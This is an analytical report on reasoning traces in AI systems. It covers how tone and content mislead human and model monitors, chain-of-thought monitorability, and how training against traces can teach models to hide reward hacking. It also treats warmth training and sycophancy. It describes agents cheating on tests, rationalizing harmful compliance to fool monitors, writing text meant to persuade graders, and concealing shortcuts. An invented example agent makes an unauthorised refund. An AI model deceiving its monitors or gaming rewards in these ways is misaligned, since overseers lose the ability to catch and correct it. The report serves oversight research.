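| Neutral | 47.0 | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5 | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound traces, so some of the omissions they did flag were probably lucky guesses. A reader can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there, whereas contradictions and invented details are present in the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

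Participants were much more likely to flag a trace when its verdict differed from the benchmark's label. They flagged 27% of sound traces when the verdict differed and 4% when it matched. For traces containing contradictions, the figures were 82% and 55%. People seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning, which makes bad reasoning hardest to catch when it supports a conclusion they agree with. Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as those who read a sound trace, while those who found one trusted it far less (1.99).

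Confident wording lowered the share of traces that people flagged and left agreement and trust almost unchanged. A company that only surveyed its reviewers about their trust would have missed the effect. Hedged wording raised the share of flagged traces by 3.4 points, but chance could easily produce a difference that small, so this is not good evidence that hedging makes readers more alert.

Park and colleagues describe the drop from 47.0% to 40.5% as a fall in error detection, but the figures for wording appear to include the sound traces. Those figures average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four types of trace and well below the 58% average for the three flawed types. Flagging a sound trace is a false alarm, so part of the drop may be an improvement due to fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording probably increased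 misses as well, although we can't tell by how much from a combined rate.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a confident sentence raised trust. The sentence explicitly stated how certain the system was, which is harder to overlook than a "definitely" in the middle of an argument. Their participants each saw all three tones and rated trust after every answer, so they could compare the tones, while Park and colleagues' participants saw only one. The questions differed too. On moral questions, trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82), which left less room for tone to affect it.

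The difference between the two studies' results probably isn't due to too small a sample. In Sun and colleagues' study, the confident sentence raised trust in the system by 0.40 points on a five-point scale compared with the hesitant one, equivalent to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The corresponding difference in Park and colleagues' study was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.4. But no one has tested the differences between the studies' designs one at a time, so explanations based on them remain guesses.

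### The same errors, read by models

Park and colleagues also gave the flawed traces to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the model, the models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of invented details and 30% to 68% of omissions. In a smaller test with five attempts per trace, 58% of omissions went undetected every time.

The instructions made a large difference, as another test shows:

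| What the researchers asked the model to do | Sound traces flagged (%) | Omissions caught (%) | Contradictions caught (%) | Invented details caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Look for three defined types of error | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Defining the errors more than doubled the share of omissions caught, without increasing false alarms. With the extra instruction to look for missing premises, the monitor caught a few more but also flagged half of the sound traces. A monitor's performance therefore depends partly on whether its operator has anticipated the right kind of error, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody has anticipated.

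The paper doesn't break down the models' results by tone. It shows that people and models have similar blind spots, but not that confident wording misleads both.

### What monitors gain from traces

Guan and colleagues tested monitors that saw only the agent's trace, only its actions (including its final answer), or everything. Their results suggest that hiding the trace so it can't mislead overseers, and judging the agent by its actions instead, would usually do more harm than good.

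Researchers can score a monitor only if they know what the agent did. In some of Guan and colleagues' tests, the agent receives a programming task that has no honest solution, so if its code passes the task's tests, it must have cheated. Other tests resemble the hint test. In these, Guan and colleagues compare the agent's answers with and without the hint to estimate how often, at a minimum, a monitor should report the hint's influence.

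Their score is

monitorability = share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

A monitor that catches 80% of violations and clears 95% of innocent runs scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. (The hint-like tests use an adjusted version of the formula.)

GPT-5 Thinking was a middling monitor when it saw only the agent's actions. It did much better when it saw only the reasoning trace, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes monitoring traces as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a later post, OpenAI released many of the tests and added results to its published safety reports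 for models from o3 to GPT-5.4.

The advantage isn't universal. Of the models that Guan and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score when monitors read its traces, but a relatively high one when they read its actions. Traces also sometimes gave no sign of trouble when the agent only had to claim that it had finished an impossible task, because such a lie needs no planning, just as using a simple hint needs no working out. Every monitor in the study came from OpenAI, so the scores for OpenAI's own models may be somewhat inflated.

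*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for a different type of model, which passes text through the same layers several times. Monitors again did much worse when they saw only the models' actions. In several examples, the trace made explicit how a cue in the prompt had affected the final answer, but the answer itself did not explain this, even though the researchers had asked for a brief explanation.

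OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists trace monitoring as one layer of protection alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review by agents. The finding in the title is somewhat reassuring about tone, because a model that can't easily control its trace presumably can't easily adopt a misleading tone on purpose, although its tone can still mislead readers unintentionally.

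### When stated reasoning changes the verdict

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) directly tested whether the wording of a trace can change a monitor's verdict. The researchers took 800 records of agents carrying out web tasks such as shopping and booking, and rewrote the reasoning while keeping the actions and screenshots the same. Nine models then judged whether the agent had completed each task. When a judge calls a failed task a success, the paper counts it as a "false positive", but for an overseer looking for failures this is a *miss*.

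A more confident style typically raised the miss rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims about the agent's progress had a larger effect than tone, raising the rate by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Reasoning that sounded slow and careful had a comparatively small effect.

Even the 5 to 10 points may overstate the effect of tone alone. In the published example of the confident style, the rewrite adds a claim that the step is efficient progress toward the right results. The researchers also wrote these versions to be persuasive, and ordinary traces may be less so.

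A preliminary experiment in the same paper shows why holding the actions constant matters. The researchers ran two agents on 50 web tasks, telling one to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both succeeded about equally often, but the two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 points. Instructing an agent this way is closer to ordinary use than rewriting a finished record, but the instruction changed what the agent reported as well as its tone, and may have changed its actions.

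The researchers tried warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning, which reduced the effect of false claims from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But judges that were harder to fool also recognised fewer genuine successes, which for an overseer means more false alarms. Removing the original traces altogether had a similar drawback, as o4-mini then recognised about 13 points fewer of the genuine successes. The researchers conclude that such remedies mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling success from failure. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and those with stronger visual reasoning were harder to mislead, so newer monitors may be too.

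A trace can also persuade by argument. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for particular behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. They then gave it written principles that ruled this behaviour out. As training progressed, the model violated the principles more often, and its traces increasingly contained arguments that the violations were consistent with them. In one trace, the justification for writing a racist essay was that the anger it caused would lead people to combat racism.

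Howe and Carroll used the original version of the same model as a monitor, with and without the trace. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the trace. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. That result is less reassuring if, as Howe and Carroll note, AI companies commonly use small, cheap models as monitors.

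The experiment shows that faithfulness isn't enough to keep a trace from misleading a monitor. As Howe and Carroll point out, a trace could perfectly record how a model rationalized its behavior and still persuade the monitor to accept the rationalization. The experiment doesn't show that the small monitor was worse overall with the trace, because the researchers counted only the cases where the trace did harm. In other cases, the trace may have revealed a violation that the answer alone didn't. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tone, since the traces contained arguments.

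These results are compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that traces help. A capable monitor gains information from a typical trace, but a trace containing an argument for the wrong verdict may hurt a weak monitor more than it helps. Hiding the trace wouldn't remove all persuasive text. While monitoring OpenAI's own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where text in the agent's final response had fooled a monitor. The text seemed designed to persuade the model scoring the agent.

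### Warmth and hesitation

None of these studies tested warmth, so the idea that a caring tone misleads overseers is inferred from research on users. One user, for example, took a chatbot's caring "thinking" text as a sign of real deliberation. An engineer checking whether an agent deleted the right file may be less easily misled, because the agent's apparent kindness is irrelevant to that question. Warmth seems more likely to matter when an overseer has to judge intentions, for example when deciding whether an unauthorised payment was an honest mistake.

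There is slightly more evidence about hesitation, but it is still thin. The careful style in *Gaming the Judge* comes closest to a direct test on monitors, and the hedged wording in Park and colleagues' study comes closest to one on people. One had a small effect and the other had no reliable effect. Neither study isolated words like "hmm" and "wait". Careful reasoning is closer to a sign of effort than of hesitation, and "might" changes how certain a claim is.

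*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of hiring, suggests that hesitation could make a monitor harsher. Models evaluated hedged and confident versions of answers to technical interview questions, with the same content in each version. One model, Llama 70B, didn't rate any of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding, but it explicitly praised five of the confident ones. If monitors treat traces in the same way, hesitation would lead to more false alarms, not more misses. But the result may not apply to monitors looking for sabotage, because the models in the study were judging competence.

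Visible doubt may not always make people more sceptical. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a language model's answers without any display of its uncertainty to answers with displays at three levels of detail. People's confidence in the answers didn't differ significantly between the four conditions.

Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw the responses in isolation. An overseer who reads one trace at a time is in the same position, so asking her whether a trace seems honest is a poor way to find out whether its tone misleads her. A proper test has her judge cases where someone else already knows the answer.

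### An audit with planted faults

A company can test its own overseers without waiting for better research. Suppose it runs an agent that handles refunds, and the rules require a manager's approval for any refund over £200. An audit could work like this:

1. Give the agent tasks in which it might break the rule, for example by making the manager slow to reply. Keep 200 runs in which it paid without approval and 200 in which it followed the rules, as confirmed from the payment records.
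2. Prepare three versions of every run: the actions with the original trace, the actions with a neutrally worded trace, and the actions alone. Keep the agent's final message the same in all three.
3. Have reviewers decide whether to flag each run, without telling them how many are faulty. A person should see only one version of any run. A model can judge all three in separate sessions.
4. Report misses and false alarms separately for each version.

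The company should plant the fault in the task rather than edit it into a finished record. If someone inserts an unauthorised payment afterwards, the trace will contain no sign of it, so traces will look less useful to reviewers than they are.

Suppose the reviewer is a model, with these invented results:

| Version | Faulty runs flagged (of 200) | Misses (%) | Sound runs flagged (of 200) | False alarms (%) |
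|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and original trace | 150 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Actions and neutral trace | 162 | 19 | 24 | 12 |
| Actions alone | 120 | 40 | 30 | 15 |

Hiding the trace would be a mistake here, because without it the monitor catches fewer faults and raises more false alarms. With the neutral wording, the monitor catches 12 more faults than with the original, but it also raises 24 false alarms instead of 20. To see whether the gain could be chance, the company should look at the faulty runs where the two verdicts differ. Suppose the monitor flagged 18 of these only in the neutral version and 6 only in the original. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The increase in false alarms could easily be chance.

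Whether the neutral wording is worth using depends on how common faults are. In 10,000 real runs with a fault rate of 1%, there would be 100 faulty runs and 9,900 sound ones. Applying the rates in the table:

| Version | Misses per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 25 | 990 |
| Neutral trace | 19 | 1,188 |
| Actions alone | 40 | 1,485 |

The neutral version catches 6 more faults but raises 198 more false alarms, or 33 for each extra fault caught. That trade is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing an unauthorised £240 refund might not do that much harm, but missing the deletion of a customer database certainly would. The difference in false alarms is very uncertain, so the company should treat 33 as a rough guide and test more sound runs before relying on it.

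Human reviewers need a larger audit, because different people judge each version and some people flag far more than others. They will probably also catch a larger share of faults in the audit than in real work. Half of the audit's runs are faulty, so reviewers will soon learn to expect faults, whereas in real work they might go days without seeing one. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an agent's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing well. Planting a few faults in a reviewer's normal work would give a more realistic miss rate, though it would take longer.

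The rewording needs as much care as the counting, because it can remove evidence. Suppose the original trace for one of the faulty runs reads:

> It's £240, so maybe this needs a manager. Hmm, but she's waited two weeks and I want to put this right for her. I'll pay it now.

A good neutral version keeps every claim:

> The refund is £240, so it may need a manager's approval. The customer has waited two weeks, and the aim is to resolve her complaint. The next step is to pay the refund now.

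A careless one drops the doubt along with the "hmm":

> The refund is £240. The customer has waited two weeks. The next step is to pay it now.

The doubt is the most useful part of the trace because it shows that the model considered the rule before breaking it, which a reviewer can't learn from the payment record. If the company tested only the careless version, which leaves the doubt out, it might find that reviewers miss more violations with neutral wording. It might then conclude that a human-like tone helps reviewers, when the extra misses came from deleting the doubt. Guan and colleagues publish a real trace in which the model considers a way round an impossible task and describes it as "arguably cheating". An editor aiming for a neutral tone might well soften that phrase.

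Even the word "wait" can be informative, since changes of course in a model's reasoning sometimes accompany real shifts in the answer it is heading toward. Any rewrite that removes the word may lose that information. The company should therefore read the 6 faulty runs that the monitor caught only in the original version. If the same kind of phrase recurs in them, such as an admission or a doubt about permission, the rewrite is probably removing evidence and needs correcting.

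It should read the other 18 as well, because rewriting changes more than tone. A model that rewrites a trace may also make it shorter or clearer, and the monitor may catch more faults for that reason. To check this, the same model can produce a fourth version that rewrites the trace but keeps its hesitations and warmth. If the monitor also catches about 162 faults when reading that version, the improvement came from the rewriting and not from the neutral tone.

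## Deciding what to show users and what to train

Once a company knows how its reasoning traces affect users and reviewers, it can change how it displays them or train the model to write them differently. The company can reverse a display change in an afternoon, and its overseers can still read the raw trace. Training changes the raw trace, so overseers as well as users have to rely on the altered version.

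### What companies have shown

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed users a summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor traces for misbehaviour, such as a model manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the trace to follow its policies or please readers. But a trace without that training might contain things the company didn't want users to see. OpenAI also mentioned the user experience and its competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on the traces. It admitted that users would lose something, and said it would try to compensate by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

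DeepSeek took the opposite approach in January 2025. Its chatbot displayed R1's raw trace in full, and its interface for developers returned the trace alongside the answer. Users were therefore reading traces that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write in a conversational style. A few weeks later, OpenAI made its summaries more detailed but kept the raw traces hidden.

Anthropic treated what to show users and what to train as separate choices, which DeepSeek had combined. In February 2025 it let users read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw trace, but it hadn't given the trace the "character training" that shapes Claude's replies, because it wanted the model to think as freely as possible on the way to an answer. It warned that the thinking would sound more detached and less personal than the answers, and might include wrong or half-formed ideas. Anthropic hoped that visible thinking would help users check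 answers and help researchers notice when the reasoning contradicted the reply. But it wasn't sure that the trace faithfully reflected the model's reasoning. It also worried that people could use the trace to get round safeguards, and that a model might hide some of its thoughts if it learned that people could read them.

Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long traces, which it said was necessary for only about 5% of them. Google switched its developer tools from raw traces to summaries in the same month. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withheld the raw traces of their leading models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read its raw traces, though OpenAI advises developers using its gpt-oss models to filter or summarise the traces before showing them to users.

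Future models may write out less reasoning that could be shown to users. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. A commentary on the same news, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, notes that no one had yet reported a practical problem with Astra's traces.

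### Choosing a display

Showing reasoning is one way to help people judge an answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another, called *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts snap judgments so that people have to think. It cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tried three versions: asking people for their own decision first, making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and showing the suggestion only on request. These reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing explanations, but people liked the most effective versions least.

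| Display | What it offers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Everything the model wrote, including doubts and dead ends | People accepted more right answers in Palod and colleagues' small study but solved fewer problems in Fernandes and colleagues' |
| Summary | The main steps in readable form | Raised trust but not scores in Fernandes and colleagues' study |
| Status label, such as "planning" | A sign that the system is working | Apparently none on appropriate reliance |
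| Trace on demand | Reasoning for people who want it and less clutter for the rest | A button made no significant difference to trust or acceptance in Sun and colleagues' study |
| Arguments for and against | Reasons to doubt the answer as well as to accept it | People accepted the fewest wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study, though this could be chance |
| User's own answer first | A judgment that the system hasn't yet influenced | Part of the approach that reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment |

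Asking users for their own answer first has the best support, but it doesn't fully protect their judgment. In Chen, Gao and Liang's study, visible reasoning made participants slightly more deferential even after they had decided for themselves. The extra step also takes time, so it suits a manager choosing between candidates better than someone looking for a recipe.

A trace shown only on request can help only the people who open it. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI search summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to check the source. The people who do open a trace may be the ones who already doubted the answer.

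A status label contains too little information to help anyone judge an answer. If the screen shows "evaluating" whenever the model is generating text, a user may think the system has checked something. A progress bar would show that the user needs to wait without implying that anything has been checked.

### Whether summaries add or remove human-like cues

A summary can be more hesitant or warmer than its trace, or less so. Suppose a user asks whether her passport is valid for a trip that ends on 10 December. The raw trace reads:

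> Her passport expires on 4 March and the trip ends on 10 December, so she'll have just under three months left. I think this country requires three months, but I'm not certain. Hmm, if so, she's six days short.

One possible summary is brisk:

> Checked the expiry date against the entry rules. The passport is six days short of the required three months.

Another is friendlier:

> I looked carefully at the entry rules because I want her trip to go smoothly. Her passport is six days short of the required three months.

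Both versions leave out "I'm not certain", which was the user's best reason to look up the rule. The friendlier version also adds a wish and a claim of being careful that aren't in the trace.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens. It must depend heavily on the summariser's instructions, as the tone of the rewritten reasoning did in Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment. A researcher could measure it by summarising an open-weight model's traces and recording whether each cue appears in the trace, the summary or both. Here are invented results for 500 pairs:

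| Cue | In both | Only in the trace | Only in the summary | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 60 | 240 | 10 | 190 |
| Warmth | 15 | 10 | 95 | 380 |

This summariser removed hesitation from 240 of the 300 traces that had it (80%) and added warmth to 95 of the 475 that lacked it (20%). Comparing only totals before and after summarising would be riskier, because a summariser that removed warmth from 50 traces and added it to 50 others would seem to have changed nothing.

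A shorter text will lose some cues, and losing a bare "hmm" may not matter. The researcher should therefore also count how many doubts remain about claims the answer depends on, such as the three-month rule. Only the companies can run this test on their own products, because outsiders don't have the raw traces.

### The case against giving users reasons

Lack and colleagues would go further than changing the display. They want to actively discourage people from asking models for user-facing reasons at all.

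The paper argues that human-like cues make a system seem able to reason, and so seem like something a person could leave a decision to. But seeming able to reason isn't enough to make people defer. We don't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose, even though everyone can think. According to the paper, people defer when they also believe that the system knows more or reasons better than they do. Decades of publicity about machines matching or beating experts have encouraged that belief.

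The combination worries Lack and colleagues because people who accept something as an authority can defer to its judgment instead of weighing it alongside the other evidence. In a clinical study they cite, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't". Users may also assume that a system that does one task well can do similar ones, but a model that reliably detects pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at recognising rarer diseases.

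They think more faithful traces wouldn't solve the problem, because a reader may accept a wrong answer even when the trace accurately describes how the model reached it. Drawing on work by London, they compare AI tools to drugs. Doctors can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works if good trials show that it helps patients. A hospital should likewise look for evidence that an AI tool improves outcomes, whatever reasons the tool produces.

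The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. Researchers could test its central claim by separately varying a trace's tone and what people learn about the system's track record. If the claim is right, human-like wording should increase deference mainly among people who think the system is better than they are. Lack and colleagues accept that traces don't necessarily increase deference and that much depends on the reader. They cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which laypeople who saw explanations relied too much on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

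The comparison with drugs is convincing about average reliability, but it doesn't address individual cases. A trial might establish that a tool gives good advice for 95% of patients, but a doctor can't learn from it whether her patient is among the other 5%. If the trace includes the assumption that he takes no other medicines, and she knows he takes warfarin, she has a good reason to reject the advice. If the hospital hides the trace for being too persuasive, she won't see that assumption.

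Pang and colleagues argue that users should be able to act on what they find in a reasoning trace. Their prototype, Hippo, arranges the trace as a tree of topics. Users can edit, add, delete or regenerate parts of the tree before they read the answer, and Hippo pauses with a question for them when the reasoning depends on information about them that the model lacks. An early version paused at every part of the tree, which required too much attention. Once the answer appears, users can hover over a sentence to see which parts of the tree relate to it.

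In a study with 16 people, participants reported more control over the reasoning, better understanding of it and more awareness of its assumptions with Hippo than with a simpler interface. They were also more confident in their final decisions. This confidence isn't evidence of better decisions, because Hippo is for personal choices with uncertain trade-offs, and Lack and colleagues worry about unjustified confidence. The simpler interface also allowed editing, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of Hippo's tree and questions.

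Editing a reasoning step also works only if the model uses that step. If a user deletes "she probably wants a beach" and the model still recommends Cancun, the step may not have affected the recommendation. Developers who let users edit reasoning should measure how often an edit changes the answer. Otherwise, users may think they control the answer when they don't.

Lack and colleagues' caution makes sense for high-stakes advice, but a general rule against showing reasons would remove useful information along with the persuasive voice. Users mostly need to know the assumptions they might be able to correct, and a line like "assumes no other medicines" states one without sounding like a person thinking. Even this may not help much, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of assumptions and found that it didn't make people meaningfully more accurate.

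### Google's accidental penalty

Changing how a reasoning trace is displayed doesn't change the model, but training can put pressure on the trace itself. Google has described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to *reward hacking* (earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest such hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

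The 61% fall overstates how much openness changed because it measures words, not shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. This is a rough estimate, since suspicious features are only an indirect sign of a shortcut. Still, anyone judging the run by its vocabulary would have thought it was going well.

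In a comparable run after Google had removed the trace from view, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

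Suppose, for example, that a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. A grader also subtracts 0.7 whenever the trace mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the trace | 1.0 | 0.3 |
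| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hiding a shortcut brings the model no extra reward unless training penalizes shortcuts that appear in its reasoning trace. Under that penalty, an honest attempt gets more reward than a visible shortcut, but a hidden shortcut gets more than either. The penalty can improve behaviour for a while if the model rarely takes hidden shortcuts at first, but once it happens to take some, training makes them more common. A shortcut is harder to hide if the model can't work it out without writing it down.

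OpenAI deliberately tested this kind of training in 2025. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor's verdict on the trace to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light, but that under strong pressure models can learn to hide their intentions and continue to misbehave. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement in behaviour to keep traces informative.

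OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces, but found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It described the discovery in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), along with evidence that the grading hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood Research reviewed the post and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So the damage isn't inevitable, and probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and what the grader rewards.

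Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of traces to the reward while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the effects of such incidents can outlast the affected model. If a developer uses that model's traces to start training the next one, the new model may partly inherit the habit of leaving things out of its traces.

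### Training a trace for tone

None of these cases involved training a trace to sound sober, honest or kind, and no published experiment seems to have tested how that would affect disclosure. The risk is inferred, though fairly directly, because a grader's score for tone is also based only on the text.

Suppose a company rewards traces for sounding kind. A user shares her business plan, and the model writes in its trace, "This loses money on every order, but she'll be upset if I tell her. I'll praise the logo." The grader gives this a low score. The model could earn a higher score by telling her about the losses, or by still praising the logo but leaving the reason out of the trace. If it leaves the reason out, the user still gets bad advice, and an overseer can no longer tell that the praise was insincere.

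Rewarding a model for sounding sober could similarly remove lines like "I haven't run the tests, hopefully they pass", and rewarding it for sounding honest could add lines like "I should be transparent here", which it can write whether or not it is then transparent.

The danger of training away an unwanted tone depends on how much that tone overlaps with useful evidence. Training a model not to write a bare "hmm" puts little pressure on it to hide a shortcut. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, "wait" disappeared while accuracy rose, though they didn't measure whether the traces became less informative. But graders can't always separate tone from evidence in a phrase like "arguably cheating".

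Fine-tuning on reworded traces, as DeepSeek did with R1, puts less direct pressure on the model than a penalty does, because no grader rewards it for hiding something it has just done. But if the person or model rewording the traces deletes doubts to make the text flow, a model trained on them may learn to leave out its own doubts.

OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their traces, but this may not be true of every developer's models. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling its trace, and that Gemini models in general are better at it than OpenAI's. If so, training Gemini models to change the tone of their traces might lead them to omit more than OpenAI's models would.

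### What warmth training does to answers

The closest evidence on training for tone is about answers, not reasoning traces. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to sound warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the replies' meaning and factual accuracy.

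The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

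To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered.

However, the rewriting changed more than tone. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints the instructions, which call for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and for replies that validate the user's feelings. A model trained on such replies could learn to reassure people when it shouldn't. The instructions also discourage filler words like "oh", so the experiment provides little evidence about hesitation.

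Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data instead. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source and, unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, also trained versions on the replies in their original wording. The original replies often did as much damage as the warm ones. In the DeepSeek model, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. The researchers argue that training on long chats, whatever their tone, prepares a model poorly for short factual questions.

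They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version used warm replies throughout, and the other adapted the tone to the task, such as a firm tone for users with false beliefs. Most of the losses shrank, but the results for honesty complicate the paper's conclusion. The honesty test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. The table gives honesty scores as percentages:

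| Model | Before training | Chats, original replies | Chats, warm replies | Test-like examples, warm replies | Test-like examples, adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 34 | 42 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 63 | 65 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 42 | 57 | 55 | 62 |

On the chats, the warm replies left all three models at least as honest as the original replies did, which supports Shi and colleagues. On the test-like examples, warm replies lowered honesty in every model, and the adapted tone always did better. The test has only 125 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The adapted replies probably also differed in content, since a firm reply to a false belief is more likely to contradict it. Still, warmth itself may lower honesty. When the same researchers rewarded one model for empathy in a preliminary experiment, its honesty and factual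 recall fell.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues' models all had about 8 billion parameters, as did the one model that lost general knowledge in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Almost any fine-tuning may degrade small models, which would make the effect of warmth easier to see in larger ones.

*FIGS* (2026) found that an existing sycophancy scorer can flag replies that are merely warm, such as "You're not wrong to want transparency, but tone matters in public confrontations." Ibrahim and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main results by counting wrong answers to questions with known answers.

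Neither study trained a reasoning trace to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues' five models don't normally write one, and Shi and colleagues reworded ordinary chatbot replies. A warm trace might do more harm than a warm answer, because the model generates its answer from the trace, and a line like "I don't want to upset her" could steer it toward agreement. It might do less harm if the warm lines don't affect the answer. To find out, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a reasoning model on warm traces and another on neutral versions of the same traces, with identical answers, then compare how often each copy makes errors and discloses hints.

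### Rewriting a summary instead

A company that wants its users to read something calmer or friendlier can leave the trace alone and have a separate model write the summary. No reward for tone then reaches the model that does the reasoning. The disadvantage is a second source of error. If the trace mentions an influence on the answer with probability f, and the summariser keeps such mentions with probability k, users learn about the influence with probability

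f × k

As an invented example, suppose traces disclose 70% of influences and the summariser keeps 80% of those disclosures. Users then see 56% of influences, while overseers with access to the raw traces see 70%. If the company instead trained the trace for tone and disclosure fell to 50%, both groups would see 50%. A poor summariser could easily show users less than a lightly trained trace would. But the company can measure a summariser's omissions by comparing each summary with its trace, whereas it has no original to compare with a trained trace.

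The summariser can also add things, such as a claim that the model looked carefully at the passport rules. The company should therefore instruct it to keep doubts about any claim the answer depends on, and not to add wishes, feelings or checks that aren't in the trace. If an audit shows that it still drops doubts, the company can change the instructions and run the summariser on the same traces again.

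Training can put pressure on reasoning traces even if no grader reads them. Suppose users see a summary of the trace with each answer and rate the response, and the company uses those ratings to train the reasoning model. Traces that lead to pleasant summaries will then earn more reward. A company that wants to avoid this should train only on ratings from people who saw just the answer.
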